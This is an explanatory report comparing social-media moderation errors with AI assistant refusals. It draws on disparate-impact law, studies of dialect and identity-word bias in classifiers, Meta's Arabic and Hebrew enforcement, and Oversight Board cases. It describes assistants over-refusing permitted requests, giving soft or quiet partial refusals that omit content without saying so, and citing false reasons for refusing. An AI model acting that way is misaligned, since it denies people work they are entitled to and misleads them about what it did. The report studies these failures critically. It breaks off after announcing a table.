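# What unequal errors in platform moderation teach about AI refusals

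## What do removing a post and refusing a request have in common?

In platform moderation, a social media company decides which posts to remove, demote, label or keep. Companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once relied mainly on paid reviewers and now rely mainly on software. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude face a similar decision with each request, which they can fulfill or refuse. A refusal here means any failure to do the task because the model, or a filter attached to it, treats the request as unacceptable.

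For about a decade, researchers and users have documented that automated moderation makes more mistakes with some people's posts than with others'. The people whose posts it misjudges more often are frequently those it is meant to protect. Much less is known about AI assistants. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) noted that researchers had studied wrongful blocking by generative AI less than its failures to block. Comparing moderation with assistants requires a fairly concrete description of each system and a few terms, some from employment law.

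### One post

Suppose a woman writes on a friend's page, "Happy birthday to my favourite old queer." For much of the twentieth century "queer" was an insult, and from some people it still is. Many gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people now call themselves queer, and the friend is one of them. The word is a mild example of reclaimed language, which means slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves for pride, solidarity or humour.

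Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two systems. A machine learning model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (so that fewer people see it) or send it to a human reviewer. In practice the prediction is a score, and the company sets the thresholds. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, posts above 0.9 are deleted, and posts between 0.6 and 0.9 go to a reviewer. If the birthday post scores 0.93, it is deleted before any employee reads it. If it scores 0.7, it waits for a reviewer who doesn't know the two friends and may misread how they talk to each other. If it scores 0.4, the system takes no action.

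These numbers are invented, but Meta faces the same choice. It concedes that technology set too aggressively "will remove millions of non-violating posts", while a laxer setting lets altered copies of banned material through. The software also acts, without making a prediction, on anything that matches or nearly matches content Meta has already ruled against, so one bad ruling on a popular image can take down its copies too.

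People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), and the company has thousands of reviewers, so most removals happen automatically. Even a good filter that wrongly flagged one harmless post in every thousand would make a million mistakes per billion harmless posts. The human share may shrink further. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) outlines a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people keep the most consequential decisions, such as final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. The author of a deleted post can still appeal.

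### One request

Suppose the same woman asks an assistant to write a birthday toast that calls her friend "my favourite old queer". Her request can fail at four points.

A request may go through a moderation filter before the model answers. The filter is a separate classifier, a small AI system that checks posts, prompts or model outputs against a policy. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's Fable models run these checks on every request. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, with a notice to the user, but some requests are stopped outright. The checks mainly target offensive cybersecurity, parts of biology, some AI development work and attempts to extract the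 model's reasoning. A request for a toast should fall outside those categories, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, also lists a catch-all category called "general harms" and warns that benign work can trigger it.

If the request gets through, the model's own trained behaviour comes next, and it can be surprisingly sensitive to wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, and the phrasing alone changed how that intent appeared.

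For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI replaced this with a method called safe completion. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a reward, *r = h × s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Because the two scores are multiplied, a reply gets no reward if it is truly unsafe and little if it is useless, whatever its other score.

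The formula works well if the grader reads the text correctly. Suppose the full toast scores 1 for helpfulness and a bland toast without the word "queer" scores 0.6. If the grader rates both as perfectly safe, the full toast gets the higher reward, 1 to 0.6. If the grader mistakes the word for borderline abuse and gives the full toast a safety score of 0.5, its reward falls to 0.5, below the bland toast's 0.6, and training pushes the model towards dropping the word without saying so. These scores are made up, and Yuan and colleagues did not test such a case, but the arithmetic follows from their reward.

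The operator also has a say. An operator is a business that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a greeting-card company with a toast-writing app. (OpenAI calls this business the "developer", but this report uses that word for the company that trains the model.) In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: fixed root rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. If the card company has written "no slurs" into its instructions, the model should follow that over the woman's wishes, and she may never learn that the instruction exists. OpenAI gives operators this latitude, reasoning that overly restrictive ones will lose out in an open market. That seems plausible for restrictions that annoy everybody,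 but the market is a weaker safeguard when a restriction bothers only two customers in a hundred.

Finally, a filter may check the reply itself. Drawing on earlier research, Dai and colleagues modeled ChatGPT as a system that runs both the prompt and the reply through OpenAI's moderation filter and shows the reply only if neither is flagged. Anthropic's filters can also stop a reply partway through, and the company tells programmers to discard the part they have already received.

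People write the policies and label the training data, as Dai and colleagues point out, but no human reviewer looks at the toast while the woman waits.

### What the person sees

An open refusal is easy to recognize because the user sees a message such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" or, in some products, an error code. Dai and colleagues measured open refusals by asking models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, which should seldom violate any policy. In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The models' stated reasons were not very trustworthy. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, yet it had repeated longer articles. Some of the 3.9% may therefore not be refusals in the sense used here, and we can't tell which ones from the model's explanations.

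A soft refusal evades the task without openly declining it. An assistant asked for the toast might instead write three paragraphs on the history of the word "queer". When Dai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it instead produced text that described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China".

Partial compliance gives the acceptable part of what someone asked for and leaves out the rest, such as a warm toast without the offending word. Whether this is a good outcome depends largely on whether the reply admits the omission. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, say a model should avoid delivering a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why. They would let the model keep its reasons to itself but not hide that it is declining. Dai and colleagues are harsher on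 quiet refusals and call them deceptive. Their refusal rates leave out these quiet forms, so the fall from 3.9% to 1.2% between two OpenAI models is a fall in open refusals, and some of it could be due to quiet refusals replacing open ones.

Improving how a model refuses does not necessarily change whom it refuses. The technique in *ALTSTEER* (2026) is designed to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. Someone whom the model wrongly refused before would still get a refusal, though a more useful one.

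An account ban penalizes the person and blocks all their later posts or requests. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day, and AI companies close accounts too. Small errors can add up to a ban. Under a four-strike rule, for example, if a platform wrongly flags 4% of a user's harmless posts, the user will reach the limit after about 100 such posts on average, or about 200 if the rate is 2%.

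### Neutral rules and uneven results

None of the rules described so far mentions a group of people, but a rule or system that is neutral on its face can still burden one group more than others. US employment law calls this disparate impact. The idea goes back to the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black employees at a power plant challenged the company's requirement of a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for certain jobs and transfers. Neither measured the ability to learn a particular job. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". It made business necessity the test, so an employer whose requirement shuts out Black applicants has to show that it relates to doing the job.

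The legal doctrine of disparate impact is now in dispute. Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*, a law firm's note for employers, recounts that Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional. Here the term describes only a pattern in results. Applying it to a filter doesn't imply that the filter is illegal or that anyone intended the pattern.

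Dialect is a simple example. African American English (AAE, or AAVE in some studies), which many Black Americans speak, has its own consistent grammar. "He be working" means he usually works or has a steady job, while "he working" means he is working right now. Swapping the two is a mistake, just as confusing "he works" with "he is working" is in standard English. A platform's ban on hostile posts doesn't mention dialect, but it has a disparate impact on people who write AAE if the platform's filter scores harmless AAE as hostile more often than other harmless English, whatever the reason.

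### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is an acceptable item that a system wrongly flags, removes or refuses, such as the deleted birthday post. A false negative is an unacceptable item that gets through, such as the same word from a stranger who means it as abuse. For a given filter, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error produces more of the other, and a company may deliberately accept many false positives. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A retrained classifier later cut the biology blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the developer's own policy allows.

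The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the system wrongly blocks. Only acceptable items enter the calculation, and that matters for groups that attract a lot of abuse. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, point out that text connected with a marginalized group may well contain more real hate speech, so a raw count of flags would mix correct decisions with wrong ones. They compute the rate on harmless text alone and then divide:

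suppression ratio = the group's false positive rate ÷ the false positive rate for everyone

Above 1, the system wrongly blocks the group more often than the average. Take a platform with 10,000 harmless posts, 1,000 of them by members of one group:

| | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| All posts | 10,000 | 220 | 2.2% |

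The ratio is 4 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.8. Members of the group are twice as likely as other users to have a harmless post flagged, but the ratio is below 2 because "everyone" includes the group, whose higher error rate raises the average. This effect grows with the group's share of posts. If the group wrote half of them, with the same rates of 4% and 2%, the overall rate would be 3% and the ratio only 1.3. The ratio also doesn't show how common the errors are, since rates of 0.04% and 0.022% would give 1.8 as well. Proebsting and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a small rate can make a large disparity hard to see.

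A bigger weakness is that people have to decide which posts are harmless. If those who label the test data misread the birthday message in the same way as the filter, they record its removal as correct, and it drops out of the calculation. Proebsting and colleagues also built their measure for text *related to* a group, whoever wrote it, whereas the table counts posts *by* a group. The same formula works for both, but a filter could treat gay users fairly and still block novels about them.

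Newer assistants still have to guess intent to some extent, even though safe completion directs attention to what the model writes rather than to what the user means. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model declines when a user expresses a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Checking the output also doesn't help much with the toast, because the same few words are affectionate from one person and cruel from another. A platform's filter faces the same difficulty with the post. The comparison to test is therefore that both systems infer intent from text, at scale, under a general rule. If that combination made moderation fail some groups more than others, we would expect assistants to fail many of the same people.

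## Whose speech did platforms wrongly remove?

Social media companies hold the only full records of what they remove, and they mostly publish totals. Outsiders have had to rely on leaked rules, individual cases, surveys of users, and tests in which researchers run existing posts through a classifier. An individual case proves that a removal happened but doesn't show how common such removals are. Surveys cover many people but depend on their memory and their view of the rules. Classifier tests give exact scores, but often for posts that no platform took action on.

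Most of this evidence concerns Facebook and Instagram. Much of it covers abuse that the platforms left up, often aimed at the same people whose harmless posts they removed.

### Rules that ignored race

*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, June 2017) described the rules that Facebook gave its human reviewers. Reviewers had to delete attacks on groups defined only by protected traits, such as race and gender. Age was not a protected trait, so the rules protected "white men" but not "black children."

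Angwin and Grassegger opened with a post by Clay Higgins, a US congressman, that called for the slaughter of "radicalized" Muslims and ended "Kill them all." Facebook's reviewers left it up. They may have done so because "radicalized" limits the target to a subgroup of Muslims, much as "children" in "Black children" limits it to a subgroup of Black people.

Later that year the news organization ProPublica, which had published the first investigation, reported that Facebook was temporarily blocking activists for civil rights and women's rights, a penalty users called "Facebook jail". Meanwhile, pages run by groups that the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as hateful had verification checkmarks and donation buttons. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) cites press reports about Carolyn Wysinger, an activist and podcast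 host who wrote a critical reply to a racist post. Facebook deleted her reply as hate speech and warned of a harsher penalty if she posted it again.

Journalists pick cases like these because they are striking, so the cases aren't evidence of how often reviewers made these decisions. They do show that the written rules could lead to such decisions.

Facebook's software had a similar bias. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), summarizing reporting by the Washington Post, company researchers asked thousands of users in 2019 to rank abusive posts. Respondents, including white conservatives, consistently rated posts aimed at minority groups as the most harmful. Yet the automated system detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. The researchers proposed retuning it to focus on hate speech against Black, Jewish, LGBTQ,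 Muslim and mixed-race people. Executives rejected the plan, partly because they feared a backlash from "conservative partners". Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had adopted parts of the proposal, and that adopting all of it would have meant fewer automated removals of hate speech.

Facebook later made some changes. WBUR's *Facebook To Start Moderating Anti-Black Comments More Than Anti-White Ones* (2020) covered an early-stage project to end "race-blind" moderation and focus on hateful language against Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ users.

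None of this coverage gives an error rate, and many of the removals may not have been errors under the platforms' own rules. If the policy bans insults against any race, software that deletes an insult against white people has applied the policy correctly. The rule itself burdened Black users who wrote angrily about racism, so a better classifier would not have helped them.

### What users reported in 2020

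Haimson and colleagues at the University of Michigan surveyed 909 American adults in the fall of 2020 to learn which users lose posts most often. They recruited extra conservatives and extra members of racial and sexual minorities. They asked each person whether a site had taken down any of their content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with", and then asked the same about accounts.

About 29% of respondents reported losing content. The share was 46% among transgender respondents and 26% among cisgender respondents, and 34% among conservatives and 25% among moderates. After Haimson and colleagues adjusted for age, race, income, education and other traits, the odds that a transgender person reported a removal were still about 3.2 times those of other respondents (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.1). The odds for conservatives were 1.8 times those for moderates (1.0 to 3.0). The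 odds for Black respondents were 1.4 times those for white respondents, but the interval ran from just under 1 to 2.1, so the survey doesn't establish a difference in removed posts. Black respondents did report losing accounts significantly more often than white respondents.

These counts don't show that conservatives and transgender people have the same grievance, because the counts mix correct removals with mistakes. Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each and the platform removes 60 from each. In the first group, 60 posts broke the rules, and the platform removed 50 of them and 10 harmless posts. In the second, 20 broke the rules, and the platform removed 15 of them and 45 harmless posts. The removal rates are both 6%, but the false positive rate is 1.1% for the first group (10 of 940 harmless posts) and 4.6% for the second (45 of 980).

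Besides counting removals, Haimson and colleagues asked people to describe what platforms had removed. Two researchers sorted answers from 207 conservative, transgender and Black participants into categories, checking them against the sites' rules where they could. The table shows how many participants in each group described each kind of removal. Some participants belong to more than one group.

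| What the participant lost | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Content removed as "adult" that followed the rules | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Criticism or insults aimed at a dominant group | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Posts on racial justice or racism | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| A slur applied to oneself | 0 | 1 | 2 |

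Haimson and colleagues concluded that platforms were mostly correct to remove conservative participants' content, while removals of transgender and Black participants' content were mostly mistakes or fell into gray areas. One conservative participant had written "I hate LGBT" and disputed that this was hate speech. Facebook removed one transgender participant's coming-out post within an hour. Another reported that a site had flagged videos of their cats as sexual content.

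Some removals fell into gray areas. Platforms removed a transgender participant's post that said "Men are trash" about their own sexual assault, and a Black participant's post about anti-racism that mentioned white people negatively. A platform could defend both removals under race-blind and gender-blind rules. Someone who thinks the rules should consider who holds power will see both as unfair, but understanding the text better would not necessarily lead a platform to keep either post.

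Only three of the 207 participants complained about losing posts with reclaimed slurs, which receive a lot of attention in this debate. Participants complained far more often about losing posts about subjects such as transgender surgery or racism, or posts that criticized a powerful group.

The study has several limits. Haimson and colleagues never saw the removed posts, so they had to judge most of them from a sentence or two by the person who disagreed with the decision. They disclose that they are all politically liberal, which could have influenced close calls. The question also leaves out anyone who accepted a removal as fair, so a group that is quicker to object will appear to suffer more. Volunteer moderators or other users with administrative powers, not the platform, seem to have made about 23% of the removals.

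Another study avoided the problem of self-report by observing what users shared. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* describes work in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues, who followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Twitter suspended pro-Trump users substantially more often than pro-Biden users, but the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. We would therefore expect a gap in suspensions even under a neutral policy against misinformation, though this doesn't prove that Twitter was neutral.

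Participants also complained about what the platforms tolerated. One said Facebook found nothing wrong with reported anti-Black comments but quickly removed criticism of white people. Several transgender participants said Twitter punished them for swearing at their harassers but left the harassers alone. These reports fit the earlier leaks, but they are fairly weak evidence because conservatives were about as likely to say that others got away with similar posts.

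### Scoring drag queens' tweets

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that rates how "toxic" a text is. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Dias Oliva and colleagues draw on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness" to explain this. Some LGBTQ people trade friendly insults, partly as practice for coping with hostility from outsiders. When the researchers read the tweets themselves, they found cases where a conventionally offensive word meant something else between the speakers, and Perspective had failed to detect the difference.

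This was a test of a tool on tweets that were already public on Twitter. It shows what could happen on a site that deleted posts by toxicity score. How many tweets such a site would delete depends on its threshold, as with the birthday post, and on how many individual tweets score above it. The comparison of accounts doesn't show how many do.

The comparison with white nationalists also needs some care, because toxicity is close to rudeness and a white nationalist can argue for racial separation politely. A low toxicity score for that argument may be accurate. But if a platform uses the score to measure hate, it will remove affectionate insults and leave polite bigotry up.

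### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts about the conflict. On the recommendation of the Oversight Board, a body that can overturn Meta's decisions, Meta hired a consultancy called BSR to investigate. BSR published its review in September 2022.

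BSR had access to Meta's internal data, which outside researchers almost never get. It also examined individual removals and interviewed staff and affected people. It concluded that Meta wrongly removed Arabic content more often than Hebrew content, even after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language. Meta's software also flagged potentially violating Arabic content at much higher rates than Hebrew content.

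Part of the reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Arabic one was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta may also have sent posts to Arabic-speaking reviewers who didn't know the dialect, and if they made mistakes, the classifier trained on their decisions would have learned those mistakes. On peak days Meta had up to ten times the usual number of cases, and it had too few reviewers in either language.

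Meta caused some of the damage by blocking a single hashtag. A worker at one of its contractors was copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. Meta hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss events at the mosque.

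Meta's policy on dangerous organizations also burdened Palestinians in a way that more accurate enforcement would not have fixed. The policy banned praise of groups that the US government designates as terrorist, including Hamas, which governs Gaza. It made no exception for praise of what such a group did as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule in ordinary political talk, and the penalties were especially severe.

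Meta mostly made the opposite error with Hebrew content. It had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the preceding weeks, so it left up more posts that broke its rules. Palestinians and Arab Israelis could lose their own posts and still face incitement in Hebrew. People BSR interviewed also reported that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp, which Meta owns, to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on journalists.

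Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis, and it left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas. It recorded the severity of hate speech but not its target, so it could not tell whether antisemitism had increased. Organizations that monitor antisemitism said they had found clear violations still online, though BSR could not verify their data.

BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to favour either side. It called the pattern "unintentional bias", which it defined in nearly the same terms as disparate impact.

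BSR published no error rates, which is the main weakness of its evidence. It explained that the data did not meet the standard for formal disclosure and that nobody knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules. The higher rate of flagging in Arabic could therefore partly reflect more violations. The evidence for wrongful removals is firmer because BSR could examine individual decisions, but readers still can't calculate how the rate of wrongful removals for Palestinians compared with the rate for others.

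According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations, accepted four in part, said it was assessing six, and declined one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms.

### Five reviews of one post

A real example, much clearer than the invented birthday message in the previous section, reached the Oversight Board a few months after the fighting in Gaza. An Instagram account about queer culture in the Arab world posted pictures of words used to demean effeminate men. In the caption, the author said they did not condone the words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms." Meta's policy explicitly allowed people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way.

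According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), within three hours one user had reported the post as nudity and another as sexual solicitation. One moderator took no action on the nudity report, but another, reviewing the solicitation report, removed the post as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Then someone reported it as hate speech, and a fourth moderator removed it. A fifth upheld the removal after a second appeal.

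Three of the five reviewers were wrong about a post that stated its purpose in both Arabic and English. All five were people who spoke fluent Arabic, so neither software nor poor Arabic is enough to explain the result. Meta gave its reviewers detailed instructions only in English, which may have contributed. Meta could not explain the mistakes because it did not ask reviewers to record their reasons.

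Meta restored the post largely because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form, which sent the case to a specialist team. The Oversight Board observed that this route favours posts in English and accounts that Meta's staff are likely to follow. After the Board took up the case, Meta reviewed one of the slurs and removed it from its general Arabic list, but kept it on its list for the Maghreb, in northwest Africa.

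The account's owner also told the Board that homophobic trolls left abusive comments and reported the account's posts in bulk. Moderation can therefore fail the same person in two ways, by leaving up the trolls' abuse and by removing the target's posts in response to the trolls' reports.

The Board chose this case because it was an error, so the case can't show how often reviewers misjudge reclaimed language. Meta had no figure for how accurately it distinguished permitted, reclaimed slurs from abuse, although it regularly measured the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement as a whole.

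Other removals that reached the Board resemble the complaints in the survey by Haimson and colleagues. Among the most common complaints from transgender respondents was that sites removed permitted content as "adult." In 2022, the Board asked for public comments on Instagram's removal of posts showing two transgender users without shirts, according to Hindi's (2024) article for the University of Michigan.

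### Looser rules in 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules and renamed them the Hateful Conduct policy. The new rules allow users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, among other things. Meta also narrowed its automated searches to illegal material and the most serious violations. For less serious violations, it now generally waits for a user to report the post.

Meta said it wanted to make fewer mistakes, and some of the people described above could benefit. Software that no longer searches for milder insults will delete fewer insults meant affectionately. But user reports triggered both removals of the Arabic post, and relying more on reports won't protect an account that trolls report in bulk. The same groups also now have to tolerate some insults that the old rules banned.

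The published measurements don't settle whether these users are better off. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the share of all content that the company wrongly removed in late 2025 at less than 0.1% a quarter, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Those mistakes could also affect some groups much more than others. A group that wrote 1% of all content could lose 5% of its harmless posts and add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

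Meta also reported that the prevalence of violating content, roughly how often users see it, stayed about the same in most categories. But it compared late 2025 with the previous quarter, and both came months after the rules changed. Even a comparison with 2024 would be hard to interpret, because Meta measures prevalence against its current rules, so an insult that the rules now permit doesn't count as a violation, however many people see it.

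The figures also depend on how reviewers label the samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

### Language models in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced a larger change in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026). Over the next few years, it would hand much of its enforcement to more advanced AI systems and use fewer outside contractors. The tools are built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, Meta had replaced about half of its human moderation and was aiming for more than 90% by late 2026, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators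 with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). The OECD page is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so the percentages are best treated as provisional.

In early tests, Meta's new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and they helped cut user reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Sites have wrongly removed transgender people's posts as adult content, so a drop in mistakes of that size could help transgender users considerably.

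It could also leave them relatively worse off. Suppose the false positive rate for everyone falls from 1% to 0.4%, a drop of 60%, while the rate for transgender users falls from 2% to 1.5%. Transgender users then lose fewer harmless posts, but their suppression ratio rises from 2 to 3.75. Meta did not break its result down by group and gave no figure for hate speech.

Meta said its new systems can adapt to slang, changing code words and "niche subcultures". If so, they might recognize mock impoliteness, which Perspective didn't. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. Wider coverage may protect speakers of a small language from abuse, but it may also expose them to automated mistakes for the first time. In May 2021, Arabic had a classifier and Hebrew had none, and Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful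 removals.

Outsiders can check little of this because they generally can't see deleted posts, which they would need to count mistakes. They can still survey users, study the Oversight Board's cases and run test posts through any classifier a company makes public. Even research on posts that remain up has become harder. Tech Policy Press notes that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, and that researchers consistently find its replacement less useful. X, formerly Twitter, restricted access to its data and raised the price.

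Meta says it tests the new systems for bias, but its announcement includes no results. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. If that AI misreads a dialect the same way as the AI that removes posts, the mistakes will stay hidden, as with the mislabelled birthday message.

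## Why did automated moderation misread these speakers?

Some of the wrongful removals in the previous section came from the rules or from human reviewers. Others came from classifiers, which are easier to study because researchers can train and test their own. To build a moderation classifier, a team collects posts, pays annotators to label each one as acceptable or not, and trains software to predict the labels. Bias can enter at each of these steps, and again when the platform applies its threshold for removing posts.

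Most of this research dates from 2017 to 2021 and concerns classifiers much simpler than today's language models. But assistants also learn what to refuse partly from human judgments, so each cause has a rough equivalent in their training.

### Identity words as warning signs

Researchers at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, noticed that early versions of a toxicity classifier gave an unreasonably high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the mistake to the training data, a set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

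About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3 ÷ 0.5). A classifier using only the presence of that word would make the fewest errors by labeling those comments toxic. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic ones.

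The classifier took the surrounding words into account, so it could have learned to tell "I am a gay man" from an insult. But its training data had too few harmless uses of "gay" to penalize it for missing the difference. So a classifier can become biased even if the annotators have no prejudice and every label is right.

To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the identity words harmlessly to the classifier's training data. They also trained a control version with the same number of random passages. Then they gave each version 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a Muslim person, ask me anything", and compared the false positive rate for each identity word with the overall rate. The sum of the differences fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. The classifier still sorted ordinary comments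 about as well as before.

The control makes this fairly convincing evidence that the imbalance was a cause. Still, most of the variation between words remained. The fix also depends on a manually compiled list of words, and no such list covers a dialect.

An assistant could learn the same shortcut if most of the requests about gay people or Muslims in its refusal training were hateful.

### Labels that mistake dialect for abuse

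Adding harmless examples helps only if annotators recognize harmless text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found signs that annotators often fail to do so when the text is in AAE. They studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. Tweets don't usually come with the author's race, so the researchers estimated dialect with a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built from the wording of tweets and census data on the places where people posted them. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

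Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets and 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of largely white areas. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of harmless AAE tweets and 4.5% of harmless white-aligned tweets as abusive. These rates leave out harmless tweets that the annotators had mislabelled, as happened with the birthday message.

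A company that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though its false positive rate on AAE tweets was 46.3%. Both AAE figures can be true only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets as offensive. A classifier can then be right most of the time by calling almost every AAE tweet offensive.

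On a separate set of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was AAE rather than white-aligned.

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets to test whether the annotators' lack of information was part of the cause. One group of workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group rated each tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for the AAE tweets.

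| What workers had to go on | Could offend anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. The groups rated the same tweets, so a difference in content can't explain the result.

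The experiment doesn't show which ratings were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, one extra fact changed many of the ratings that a classifier would have been trained to reproduce.

Annotators' beliefs probably contributed to the errors, along with unfamiliarity with the dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The AAE posts included harmless remarks, such as one about cutting people off to make room for better friends. Conservatives, and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate the AAE posts as toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black posts. Teaching such annotators the grammar of AAE might not change their ratings much. Perspective's scores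 for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale than to those of people who scored low.

Raters who compare two possible replies are the equivalent of annotators for assistants. A rater who finds a harmless AAE request hostile may prefer the reply that refuses it, and the assistant would learn from that choice.

### The same pattern in five datasets

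Sap and colleagues used two Twitter datasets, and both could be unusual. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including those two. They ran each classifier on tweets by users whose language the Blodgett model strongly associated with Black or white Americans. The table gives one result from each dataset.

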